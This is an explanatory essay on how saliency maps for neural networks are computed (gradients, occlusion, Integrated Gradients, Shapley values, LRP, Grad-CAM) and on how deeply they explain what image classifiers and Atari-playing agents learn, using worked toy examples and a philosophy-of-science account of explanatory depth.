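# Saliency maps and how deeply they explain what neural networks learn

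## Background: trained networks, saliency maps and symbols

A saliency map is a picture that gives each part of an input a score for its importance to the output of a neural network. The input is usually an image. The map then has the same size as the image, and people often lay it over the original as a wash of colour, strong where the output depends heavily on the pixels and faint where it hardly depends on them. Another name for it is a heat map, and the score of a single pixel is its attribution. (In the study of human vision the same term refers to the regions that draw a viewer's eyes first, which is a separate subject.)

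Researchers draw these maps because neural networks learn their own rules from data, and nobody can read those rules directly. People disagree about how far a map makes up for this, and the disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of what happens inside a network.

### From pixels to an output

To a computer, an image is a table of numbers. A greyscale frame of 80 by 80 pixels is 6,400 numbers, each giving a pixel's brightness between 0 and 1. A neural network is a long calculation that turns those numbers into a few others, such as a score for each possible label. The calculation runs in layers. Each unit in a layer takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common function keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the activations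 of one layer are the inputs of the next.

In their review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) use photographs of dogs to explain why networks stack layers. Two photographs of Samoyeds, a white, wolf-like breed, may differ at almost every pixel if the poses and backgrounds differ, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose on similar ground may match closely. A single weighted sum over raw pixels cannot group the first pair and separate the second. A stack of layers can, because each layer recombines the output of the one below. Units in the first layer typically respond to edges at particular angles and places, units in the second to arrangements of edges, and later units to parts of objects and then to whole objects. In the network pictured in the review, a photograph of a Samoyed scores 16 for "Samoyed", 5.7 for "papillon" and 0.4 for "white wolf".

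A network's scores depend on its weights, which are learned in training rather than set by hand. During training the network receives labelled examples, and a measure of error compares its scores with the right labels. An algorithm then calculates how much the error would rise or fall if each weight grew by a tiny amount. This list of sensitivities is the gradient. The algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with another small set of examples until the average error stops falling. LeCun and colleagues compare the weights to knobs, of which a typical system in 2015 might have had hundreds of millions. The algorithm finds the gradient by working backwards from the output, layer by layer. The same calculation can continue back to the input pixels, and many saliency maps start from the resulting pixel sensitivities.

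People choose the arrangement of layers, the examples and the measure of error, and training produces the rule. Anyone who has the weights can compute the output for any image, but the computation involves millions of multiplications, too many for a person to follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. Deep networks tend to be black boxes for the first reason, and the people who train them can't comprehend them any better than anyone else can. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, describes the behaviour of general-purpose models as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

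What an image becomes inside a trained network, the pattern of activations that it sets off, is the network's learned encoding of that image.

### Recognition and control

In a recognition task, such as labelling photographs, a network takes in one image and produces one set of scores, and each image is independent of the others. In a control task, a network chooses a sequence of actions in surroundings that change as it acts. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard vocabulary for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns such a task from rewards. The agent is in some state, takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, which is a single number. It aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, and it learns a policy, which is a mapping from situations to actions.

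The usual test bed is a set of arcade games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. In 2013, a system called Deep Q-Network learned joystick actions for these games from only the pixels on the screen and the score. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), Deep Q-Network used the same network layout and training procedure for every game, but a network trained on one game could not play another well.

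Control differs from recognition in ways that matter for explanation. Training photographs come labelled with the right answer, but an agent is not told the right move, and the reward for a good one may come much later. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that in the Atari game Skiing, the player gets no credit for passing between the flags until the run ends, and then gets it all at once. An agent also needs information about the recent past, because a still frame of a ball game does not show which way the ball is travelling. Designers therefore feed the network the last few frames together or give it some form of memory.

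The output is also harder to interpret than a score for a single class such as "Samoyed". Many game-playing agents estimate the future reward for each action. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) observe in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that this estimate combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. A saliency map for that estimate therefore reflects both.

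### A map of a greyhound, and what maps are for

Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* uses a photograph of a dog beside a copy of the textbook. A network that sorts images into 1,000 classes gives "greyhound" as the most likely label, with a probability of 35%. The chapter shows maps for that label from three methods. Two of them colour the dog and some patches around the book, and the third colours only the book. A viewer can check the label by looking at the dog, but cannot check whether the book contributed to it, because there is no record of which pixels the network relied on. Molnar concludes that a viewer can at most reject maps that make no sense, and cannot be very confident even about those.

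All three maps come from a network that had already been trained. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) produced one of the early maps for deep image classifiers. They trained a network on 1.2 million labelled photographs, held its weights fixed, and then asked which pixels in a given photograph would have to change least to affect the score most. Other methods blur or cover pieces of the image and record how much the output changes. Neither procedure alters the network. The map is therefore a post hoc explanation, added after training to a model that was not designed to be readable. An intrinsic explanation comes from a model that has a readable form from the start, such as a set of rules or a small decision tree.

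Some uses of saliency maps require much more of the map than others. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to locate objects in photographs. They turned each map into an outline and then a box, and entered the boxes in a 2013 contest. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had trained only on labels, never on locations. For this purpose, the map only has to be bright in the right place, whatever the reason.

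Someone checking a model needs to know what it relies on, because a network can score well by relying on something it should not. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, tested saliency maps as a way to detect this. They added a hint at the top of the Atari screen, a few pixels that encoded the move an expert agent would most probably make, and trained agents on the modified frames. They report that the maps let non-experts detect agents that earned their rewards for the wrong reasons. They also used the maps to debug agents that played poorly, by finding out what the agents based their poor decisions on.

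They also used saliency maps to follow how an agent's strategy developed, saving the agent every ten million frames of training and mapping each version. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, a bright region in one corner of the wall suggested to them that the agent had learned the value of tunnelling through. This kind of interpretation can be wrong. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), researchers moved the tunnel sideways in a Breakout agent's game, and the bright region did not move with it.

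Another reason to want an explanation is to justify a decision to the person it affects, such as a patient or a prisoner who has applied for parole. Rudin gives high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting as the two main reasons to want an understandable model, and argues that post hoc explanations are unfit for high-stakes decisions. One of Rudin's objections is that saliency maps can show which part of an image a classifier ignores, but not what it does with the rest. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a husky, for which the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence for "transverse flute".

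### One frame of Pong, described three ways

If a saliency map leaves out what the network does with the pixels, we would naturally want a description of that in words. Seeing what such a description would have to replace helps.

In the table-tennis game Pong, a ball moves between paddles at each side of the screen. At one moment in a game, the learning agent, which controls the right-hand paddle, has just returned the ball. The ball is now higher than the paddle and moving toward the other side. As pixels, this moment is an array of brightness values, nearly all of them the same, with a small cluster that differs where the ball is. If the ball moves by its own width, the cluster appears elsewhere in the array. Nothing in the array marks those values as belonging to a ball.

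In the network that Greydanus and colleagues trained, the frame passes through four layers of filters into a layer of 256 units. The units' activations form a list of 256 numbers, which might begin 0.12, −0.80, 0.03 (these figures are invented, but the real ones look no more informative). The network computes its choice of move from this list, so anything about the frame that affects the move must also affect the list. But the units aren't labelled. The height of the ball might be encoded in one unit, spread over fifty, or missing altogether because the agent doesn't need it.

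A person would describe a frame of Pong with words such as "ball above paddle, moving left". These words are symbols, which are discrete, reusable units with a meaning that people share. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) presents software that lists the category, position, size and colour of each object in a game frame. For Pong, the list has five entries: two paddles, a ball and two score displays. Comparing the vertical positions of the ball and a paddle shows whether the ball is above the paddle, and comparing the ball's horizontal position in consecutive frames shows whether it is moving left.

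In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton contrast two traditions in artificial intelligence, one based on symbols and the other on activations. In the tradition inspired by logic, a symbol has no inner structure, and its meaning comes entirely from its relations to other symbols. People wrote both the symbols and the rules for combining them. In a neural network, a concept is a vector, a list of activations, and vectors can be more or less similar. If the vectors for Tuesday and Thursday are similar, what the network has learned about one day carries over to the other without anyone writing a rule for it.

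A symbolic description like "ball above paddle" is true of thousands of frames whose pixels differ. It can be used in a rule ("if the ball is above the paddle, move up"), which other people can dispute or test on new frames. However, symbols can describe only what their vocabulary covers. OCAtari treats only small things that the player can interact with as objects, so in MsPacman the maze walls count as background. An agent that received only the object list would have trouble representing the maze.

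Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, want AI systems to explain their decisions in symbols that people already use. They class highlighted image regions as raw data, and argue that exchanging only raw data puts an intolerable load on people once a task involves long sequences of decisions and explicit knowledge. They treat whether a machine should reason in symbols internally as a separate question, and take no side on it. That separation is sensible, but it leaves room for an explanation that is readable and false. In Rudin's example from criminal justice, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. A second model that uses race might reproduce most of the predictions, but anyone who took it for an explanation would be wrong about what the first model computes. The second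 model lacks faithfulness, the usual term for how closely an explanation matches what the network does.

### The question in two parts

Pong also supplied one of the clearest examples of a misleading saliency map. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues drew saliency maps for agents that played the game well from pixels. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, roughly as one would expect for a sensible player. The researchers then made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play, even though the ball was still visible.

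The researchers got the idea of hiding the opponent's paddle from a different kind of agent they had built, which received named objects and the relations between them and chose its moves with a decision tree. When they read the tree, they saw that it compared the height of the agent's own paddle with the height of the opponent's and largely ignored the ball. The game's program makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle correlate at above 99%, and during training an agent could use either one equally well. The tree alone could not prove anything about the pixel agents, but when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, they found that both kinds of agent depended on seeing it.

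How much a person can learn about a network from knowing where it is sensitive, and whether a description in symbols would tell them more, depends on how we measure what they learn. The Pong example suggests one way, which is to test whether they can predict what the agent would do if the opponent's paddle disappeared. Someone with only the saliency map could not have predicted this, but someone who had read the tree could at least have made a good guess about the agent it belonged to.

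## How saliency maps are computed and what each one measures

Every post hoc saliency map starts from a trained network with fixed weights, one input, and one number in the network's output, such as the score for "greyhound". The methods consider different changes to the input, such as a tiny change to each pixel, the removal of a whole patch, or a gradual transition from a black image to the original. They therefore measure different things and can give opposite results for the same network.

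Two networks small enough to work through by hand show the differences clearly. Each has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which range from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). The "either" detector computes f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), so one fully present input is enough to bring the output to 1, and the other then adds nothing. The "both" detector computes g = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), so the output stays at 0 until the inputs sum to more than 1 and reaches 1 only when both are fully present. At the input (1, 1), the two detectors each output 1, but for different reasons.

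### Gradients and SmoothGrad

Simonyan and colleagues began with a case where importance is easy to define. If a score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any one image it behaves roughly like one, just as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. The weights of that local approximation are the derivatives of the score S with respect to the pixels, so the map is

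Mᵢ(x) = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

To draw a gradient saliency map, researchers feed an image into the network, pick a class, and run the backward calculation once, from the class score to the pixels. For a colour image, this gives three values per pixel, one for each colour channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest. The result measures how fast the score would change if one pixel became very slightly brighter or darker while the others stayed the same. They took the derivative of the raw class score rather than the class probability, which also rises when the scores of other classes fall.

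For the "either" detector at (1, 1), the inputs add up to 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a tiny change to either input doesn't affect the output and the map is (0, 0). For the "both" detector, a tiny change to either input changes the output by the same amount, so the map is (1, 1). The gradient distinguishes the two rules, but it gives zero importance to both inputs of the "either" detector, even though the detector's output would be 0 without them.

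This weakness is called saturation, because the inputs have already had all the effect they can have and the output has gone flat. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates it with this same "either" network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, gives a smoother example. The function 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ climbs from 0 to about 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, but its slope at x = 1 is only about 0.034. A gradient map would therefore leave x almost dark, even though nearly all of the output is due to x.

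Gradient maps of photographs also look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over places that mean nothing to a viewer. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, looked for a cause. They moved an image in small steps towards a noisy copy that a person could not tell from the original, and found that the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely along the way. Their remedy was to add random noise to the image n times and average the resulting maps:

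M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

SmoothGrad averages the derivatives over noisy copies of the image. In its original experiments, noise of 10% to 20% of the brightness range worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Sarpong and Commey show that if the derivatives keep their signs, their average is exactly the gradient of the network's score averaged over noisy versions of the image. Taking absolute values before averaging produces a map that is not the gradient of any smoothed network.

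So the cleaner map describes a smoothed version of the network, which is an improvement only if the grain was meaningless. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that it was, but allowed that scattered pixels might really be central to a decision. They judged the maps by eye because no correct map exists for comparison. The added noise can also push pixels outside the range of possible brightness. In an experiment in *AdaptGrad* (2024), the proportion of noise from such out-of-range copies reached about 12.6%. SmoothGrad also does little about saturation. With noise of 20%, the two inputs of the "either" detector almost never add up to less than 1, so the map stays at (0, 0).

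What a viewer sees in a gradient map depends partly on how it was drawn. The derivatives are negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one, so Smilkov and colleagues preferred absolute values for photographs. They also capped extreme values at the 99th percentile, because without a cap the whole map can come out nearly black. Guided backpropagation changes the calculation itself by discarding negative signals at each layer on the way back to the pixels. Its maps are sharp, but they barely change when researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers.

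### Covering and blurring

A more direct approach is to remove part of the image and run the network again. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at every position. The score for a patch p is

Oₚ(x) = S(x) − S(x with p replaced)

and it measures how far the output would fall if that patch alone turned grey. The calculation needs no access to the weights, but it does need one run of the network for every position of the square.

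One photograph shows a Pomeranian with a ball. When a square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply and the top label became "tennis ball". Another photograph shows a car with writing on it. The writing set off the strongest response in the network's last layer of filters, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside the network is therefore poor evidence that the output depends on the feature that triggered it, and covering part of the image is a way to check.

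If we cover one input of the "either" detector by setting it to 0, the other keeps the output at 1, and the map is (0, 0). In the "both" detector, covering either input takes the output from 1 to 0, and the map is (1, 1). The gradient gave the same maps, so saturation affects the largest possible change to an input as well as tiny ones. Any method that removes one thing at a time will miss a feature that has a backup. A square large enough to cover both inputs would lower the output by 1 in each detector, so the map also depends on the size of the square.

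Later methods vary what gets covered. One method in Sarpong and Commey's survey hides random parts of the image thousands of times and gives each pixel the average score of the images in which it stayed visible. Another searches for a small, smooth region that lowers the score the most when blurred.

All of these methods run the network on images unlike those in its training data, and a fall in the score may only reflect that difference. Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps*, report that once they masked more than about 20% of an image's pixels with a plain colour, classifiers labelled it a puzzle piece or something similar, whatever it showed, so the mask itself had added evidence. Blurring adds less evidence, but it may also remove less than expected. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, point out that modern networks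 handle heavily blurred images well. Rosenzweig and colleagues found that blurring the pixels that mattered most for "goldfish" and "swimming trunks" raised the probabilities of those labels, and they suggest that neither label relies on fine detail.

A second, generative network can also fill the gap with realistic content. The altered image then looks more like a training image, but someone has to check that the second network fills gaps sensibly. People can also exploit the difference between real and altered inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe work in which researchers trained a model to discriminate on real data but not on the artificial inputs that two popular explanation methods generate, so the explanations showed no discrimination.

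### Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

The gradient misses saturated features because it looks at a single point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed adding up gradients along a route instead. The route starts at a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of any evidence, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x. For an image network they suggest a black image as the baseline. The method, Integrated Gradients, gives pixel i the attribution

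IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice one makes between 20 and 300 images of increasing brightness, computes the gradient for each, averages the gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by the distance the pixel travelled. The result measures how the change in output between the baseline and the image divides among the pixels when all of them brighten together. The attributions add up to exactly F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness. For the curve 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ, the method gives x the full 0.993.

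Shapley values divide the same change in output in another way, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Start with every feature absent and add the features one at a time. Record how much the output changes when feature i arrives, repeat this for every possible order of arrival, and take the average:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(earlier features and i) − v(earlier features)]

Here v is the network's output when only the listed features are present. The Shapley value measures how much a feature adds to this output on average, over all the orders in which the features can be added. Images have too many features for an exact calculation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20. Users therefore sample some of the orders or group the pixels into larger regions.

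With (0, 0) as the baseline, both inputs to each detector equal α on the straight route. For the "either" detector, the gradient with respect to each input is 1 until α = 0.5 and 0 after that. For the "both" detector, it is 0 until α = 0.5 and 1 after that. The average is 0.5 in each case, so Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5) for both detectors. The detectors differ in whether the gradient is 0 in the first or second half of the route, and averaging discards that difference. Shapley values give the same result. In the "either" detector, the first input switched on adds 1 to the output and the second adds 0, while in the "both" detector the order is reversed. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so every attribution is 0.5.

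The two methods that cope with saturation therefore produce the same map for both rules, although the two that suffer from it produce different maps. Someone who has only the map (0.5, 0.5) can't tell whether removing x₁ would leave the output at 1, as in one detector, or drop it to 0, as in the other. They could work it out here if they also had the gradient map, but only because there are two inputs and two candidate rules.

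Completeness makes the attributions easier to read as shares of a total. Without it, the gradient and occlusion scores add up to 2 for the "both" detector, although its output is only 1, and to 0 for the "either" detector. But completeness fixes only the total, so methods can still divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the route from the baseline. Shapley values assign half to each input, because raising either one alone from zero leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result seems "somewhat subjective".

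The original mathematical argument for the straight route was that it alone satisfies a set of reasonable requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply four replacements. Each one shows that Integrated Gradients is the only method in a specified class that meets certain requirements, so it should convince only someone who accepts that class and those requirements.

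#### Compared with what?

The baseline strongly affects the result. If we start from (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), so that x₁ is already present, Integrated Gradients gives (0, 0) for the "either" detector and (0, 1) for the "both" detector. The two maps now differ, and both correctly show the effect of adding x₂ when x₁ is present. The earlier maps showed the effect of adding both inputs.

With a black baseline, black pixels in a photograph always get zero attribution, because the formula multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline. Smilkov and colleagues describe a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black counts as zero, a method that multiplies by pixel values can never highlight the ball. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the black image a natural baseline for object recognition. Sarpong and Commey, however, call a zero baseline almost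 always wrong for images and prefer a blurred copy or the average training image. They also report that switching from a zero baseline to an average one can reverse the sign of most attributions.

Shrikumar and colleagues sensibly suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they used an all-black image, because the digits appear on a black background. For DNA sequences they used the typical frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled versions of the sequence. A photograph of a street has no such obvious background.

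Shapley values have a further difficulty, because v requires the network's output when some features are absent, but a network always needs a complete input. One method fills in the absent features with values from a baseline or from unrelated examples, and another uses values that fit the features still present. The two can give very different answers when features are correlated, as in Pong, where the opponent's paddle follows the ball. If an agent reads only the height of the opponent's paddle, filling in unrelated values gives the paddle all the credit and the ball none. This matches what the agent computes, but the calculation relies on frames in which the ball and paddle are far apart, which hardly occur in play. Filling in fitting values gives the ball and the paddle about half the credit each, even though the agent ignores the ball, because the ball's position is enough to fill in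 the paddle almost perfectly. This second calculation measures what the ball reveals about the agent's output, which a reader could easily mistake for what the agent uses.

### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, works with the network's internal activations as well as its output. It treats the output score as a quantity of relevance and moves it back one layer at a time. Each unit's relevance divides among the units below it in proportion to what they contributed to its sum. In the basic rule that Sarpong and Commey give, unit i receives

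Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

where xᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to unit j in the layer above, and Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j. The total is meant to stay the same from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels. The resulting map measures how the score divides if every unit shares out its credit in proportion to what it received. Since the division fails when the bottom of the fraction is close to zero, users add a small constant there, and many apply different rules at different depths.

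LRP is closely related to the gradient, though it looks quite different. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that for networks built from piecewise linear functions, which include most image networks, the original LRP rule reduces to the gradient multiplied by the input. This product estimates how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. Sarpong and Commey limit this equivalence to networks without added constants (biases).

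DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares the network's activations on an input with those on a reference input. It divides the change in each unit's activation among the changes in the units that feed into it, which avoids the saturation problem. With a reference of (0, 0), it gives (0.5, 0.5) for the "either" detector and the same for the "both" detector.

Methods of this kind depend on how a network is wired as well as on what it computes. The "either" detector can be built as 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) or as max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the two versions agree for inputs between 0 and 1. Under the rule above, with the small constant added and the networks' own constants left out of the shares, the first version's map at (1, 1) is (0, 0), because its only hidden unit has an activation of 0 and passes no relevance to the inputs. In the second version, the hidden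 units have activations of 2 and 1 and receive relevances of 2 and −1. Both relevances split evenly between the inputs, so each input gets 0.5.

Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect because they think credit for an output should not depend on implementation details. Their argument is persuasive if the map is supposed to describe the network's behaviour, but less so for someone who wants to know how the network arrives at its answer, since the two versions work differently. Still, neither (0, 0) nor (0.5, 0.5) would help that person reconstruct the wiring.

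### Grad-CAM and its coarse grid

Many image networks are convolutional, meaning each layer applies the same small filters at every position and produces a stack of grids, one per filter. Grad-CAM makes a heatmap from the last of these stacks and stretches it over the image. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) explains that people usually choose the last convolutional layer because they expect it to offer the best compromise between meaningful features and information about position.

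The calculation has three steps. First, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every grid, and average it over each grid to get one weight per filter, αₖ. Then multiply each grid Aᵏ by its weight and add the grids up. Finally, replace negative totals with zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ(i, j))

Grad-CAM's map measures where the last layer responds with filters that, on average over the image, raise the class score. Its attributions do not add up to the score. The averaging step can also mislead, because a filter may raise the score in one place and lower it in another. The step is harmless in networks that average each grid before the final decision, and Zhang and Günther found that Grad-CAM and a version without the step scored practically the same on ordinary photographs. Face-recognition networks do not average their grids this way, and Zhang and Günther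 found Grad-CAM's maps spatially inconsistent for these networks.

The last grid is often only 7 by 7 cells, so on an image of 224 by 224 pixels each cell covers a block of 32 by 32. The map looks smooth only because enlarging the grid interpolates between cells. Enlarging it also assumes that each cell reflects the pixels beneath it, but by the last layer a cell has repeatedly combined information from its neighbours and can depend on pixels far outside its block.

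Zhang and Günther tested the assumption that each cell in the grid reflects the image area beneath it. They chose one cell at a time, adjusted the image in up to 500 small steps to drive that cell's activation to zero, and recorded which pixels had changed. In a photograph of a bear, some cells depended on a local part such as an ear, while others depended on the whole body and the background. In a face-recognition network of moderate depth, the cells roughly matched the areas beneath them. In deeper networks, cells along the top edge of the grid depended on the centre of the face. A bright patch on the forehead in a Grad-CAM map could therefore be caused by the nose. The published pictures show only one photograph and one face, so they do not establish how often this happens, but they show that the assumption does not always hold.

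### Versions for agents

The same calculations apply to agents that play games, with two complications. First, the researcher must choose whether to explain an action's score or the estimate of future reward. Second, if the input includes several recent frames, a pixel in an older frame may matter only for what it reveals about movement.

Jacobian saliency is another name for the plain gradient. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and a saliency map shows one row of it, such as the derivatives of the score for the action "up". Some agents compute the value of the situation separately from the advantage of each action, so researchers can map each one separately. Like other plain gradient maps, these can miss features that have already had their full effect on the output.

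The perturbation saliency of Greydanus and colleagues, the method behind their Breakout maps, blurs a small round area of the current frame and compares the agent's action scores before and after. With π for the list of scores, the saliency at position (i, j) is

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(frame) − π(frame blurred around (i, j))‖²

Blurring the ball makes its exact position uncertain without erasing it, so the map measures how much the agent's scores depend on fine detail at that spot. The formula sums the squared differences, so the map does not show which actions' scores rose or fell. A second map uses the same formula with the estimate of future reward in place of π.

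Object saliency removes a whole object, fills the gap with background, and records the signed change in one action's score. It gives one number per object, such as "ball" or "opponent's paddle", instead of separate values for pixels, but someone has to list the objects first. How natural the altered frame looks depends on the game, since removing one invader from Space Invaders leaves an ordinary frame but removing a paddle from Pong does not. The method is occlusion with object-shaped patches, so it also misses inputs that can substitute for each other. If an agent could manage with either the ball or the paddle, removing them one at a time would give zero for both.

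Attention saliency maps display, over the frame, weights that the network itself computes. In some agents, a layer computes a weight for each region of the frame, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on a weighted sum of the regions' encodings. The weights measure how much of each region's encoding is passed on, but not what the later layers do with it. Sarpong and Commey cite findings that very different attention weights can lead to nearly the same prediction, so a bright region may not have been necessary. When the regions are cells of a late convolutional grid, it is also uncertain which pixels each cell represents, as with Grad-CAM.

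### Unstated choices behind conflicting maps

Attribution methods that people treat as interchangeable often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations ranked the features identically.

Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which map is right, because the maps measure different things. Their taxonomy describes a method by up to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the input is compared with, which path connects the two, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity is passed back through the layers. When two methods differ in even one of these choices, a conflict between their maps reveals little about the network. For the "either" detector, (0, 0)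 is the effect of removing one input at a time, and (0.5, 0.5) is one correct way to divide credit for the output between the two inputs.

When two maps conflict, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output number and use the same units, such as pixels or regions. The next steps are to compare the baselines and how each method defines an absent feature, and then to estimate the error from sampling or from using too few steps. They count a conflict as a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks. Published maps often lack the necessary details, so they propose a ten-item checklist of what to report, including how the map was coloured and clipped.

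The taxonomy settles many disputes, but it can make the methods sound more reliable than they are. Someone who wants to know what a network has learned still has to decide which of these questions is closest to their own, and Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem showing that no method can meet even a short list of reasonable requirements at once. Some failures also occur regardless of the question asked. For example, when a Grad-CAM map highlights the forehead although the network is responding to the nose, choosing a different baseline or output would not correct the location.

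## What makes one explanation deeper than another

The "either" and "both" detectors share the map (0.5, 0.5), but someone who knows their rules can work out what each will do with any input. One account of explanation in the philosophy of science treats this ability as central, and we can use that account to compare a saliency map with other descriptions of a network.

### A rule about what would have been different

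The account comes from the philosopher James Woodward. *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman, 2022) applies it to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make the outputs of opaque models understandable.

Suppose we want to explain why a variable Y has the value y. Woodward defines an explanation as a general rule G, which relates changes in another variable X to changes in Y, together with the fact that X has the value x. Both must be at least roughly true. G must give y when X is x, and it must correctly give a different result for some other value of X, x′. A rule that meets these conditions is called an explanatory rule.

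Buijsman illustrates this with a baseball that breaks a window. Glass breaks when something hits it above a certain speed, and the ball was travelling faster than that. If the ball had been slower than that speed, the window would not have broken. The rule covers both what happened and at least one case with a different outcome.

The case in which X differs must result from an intervention, which changes X and affects Y only through X. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give the example of watering a plant with a high-pressure hose that damages it. If the plant then grows badly, we learn little about the effect of the water. Covering part of a photograph with a plain mask can mislead us in the same way, because the mask itself may make the classifier more likely to answer "puzzle piece".

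For a network b and a chosen margin of error ε, Buijsman's version requires that

G(X₁) = b(X₁) ± ε and G(X₂) = b(X₂) ± ε, with b(X₁) ≠ b(X₂)

where X₁ is the actual input and X₂ is at least one other. The rule has to follow the network's own order of dependence, which may reverse the order in the world. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow. But if a program calculates the height from the shadow, the shadow explains the program's output.

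This definition excludes some things that people offer as explanations, such as a different case without a rule. "If the Earth had been heavier, the window would not have broken" may be true, because the ball would have dropped short, but it explains little to anyone who doesn't know about gravity. The definition also excludes a rule without a different case, such as a description of a robin classifier that lists all the images it labels "robin". That list wouldn't satisfy a child who asks why a bird is a robin, because the child wants to hear about the red breast.

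Some software gives a rule for a decision and a change that would have reversed it, but doesn't connect the two. Buijsman describes a tool that explains a refused loan with a rule (under 26, a clerk, no car, an income of 800) and a separate note that an income above 900 would have led to approval. An applicant with an income of 850 can't tell from either one whether the loan would be approved.

Strictly speaking, a network is a mathematical function, and nothing inside a function causes anything. Páez makes this objection to causal accounts of networks in *Axe the X in XAI*, and Buijsman later accepted in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that the dependence of output on input is not causal. This changes little in practice, because we can still alter an input, hold everything else fixed and compute the result, which is all the definition requires here.

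### How rules differ in depth

Woodward's conditions set a low bar. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine a plant whose height Y depends on the water X₁ and fertiliser X₂ that it receives:

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

where U stands for unknown sources of error. If the equation correctly predicts how much taller the plant would have grown with a little more water, it explains the height. But it fails if someone pours the whole season's water on the plant on the last day. A theory of how plants grow would presumably still hold in many such cases, and Hitchcock and Woodward would call it deeper for that reason. The more changes a rule can survive, the more questions of the form "what if things had been different?" it lets us answer.

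"Explanatory Generalizations, Part II: Plumbing Explanatory Depth" lists seven ways in which one rule can improve on another. For example, it may be more accurate over the same range of changes, or hold over a wider range. The actual case may lie well inside that range rather than at its edge, and the range may have no gaps close to the actual case. To show why gaps matter, Hitchcock and Woodward add terms to Galileo's law of falling bodies that vanish at a few chosen heights, so that the altered law is right at those heights and wrong everywhere between them. They conclude that the altered law explains nothing, not merely that its explanation is shallow. A rule about a neural network may have the same fault if it has been checked on only a few scattered images.

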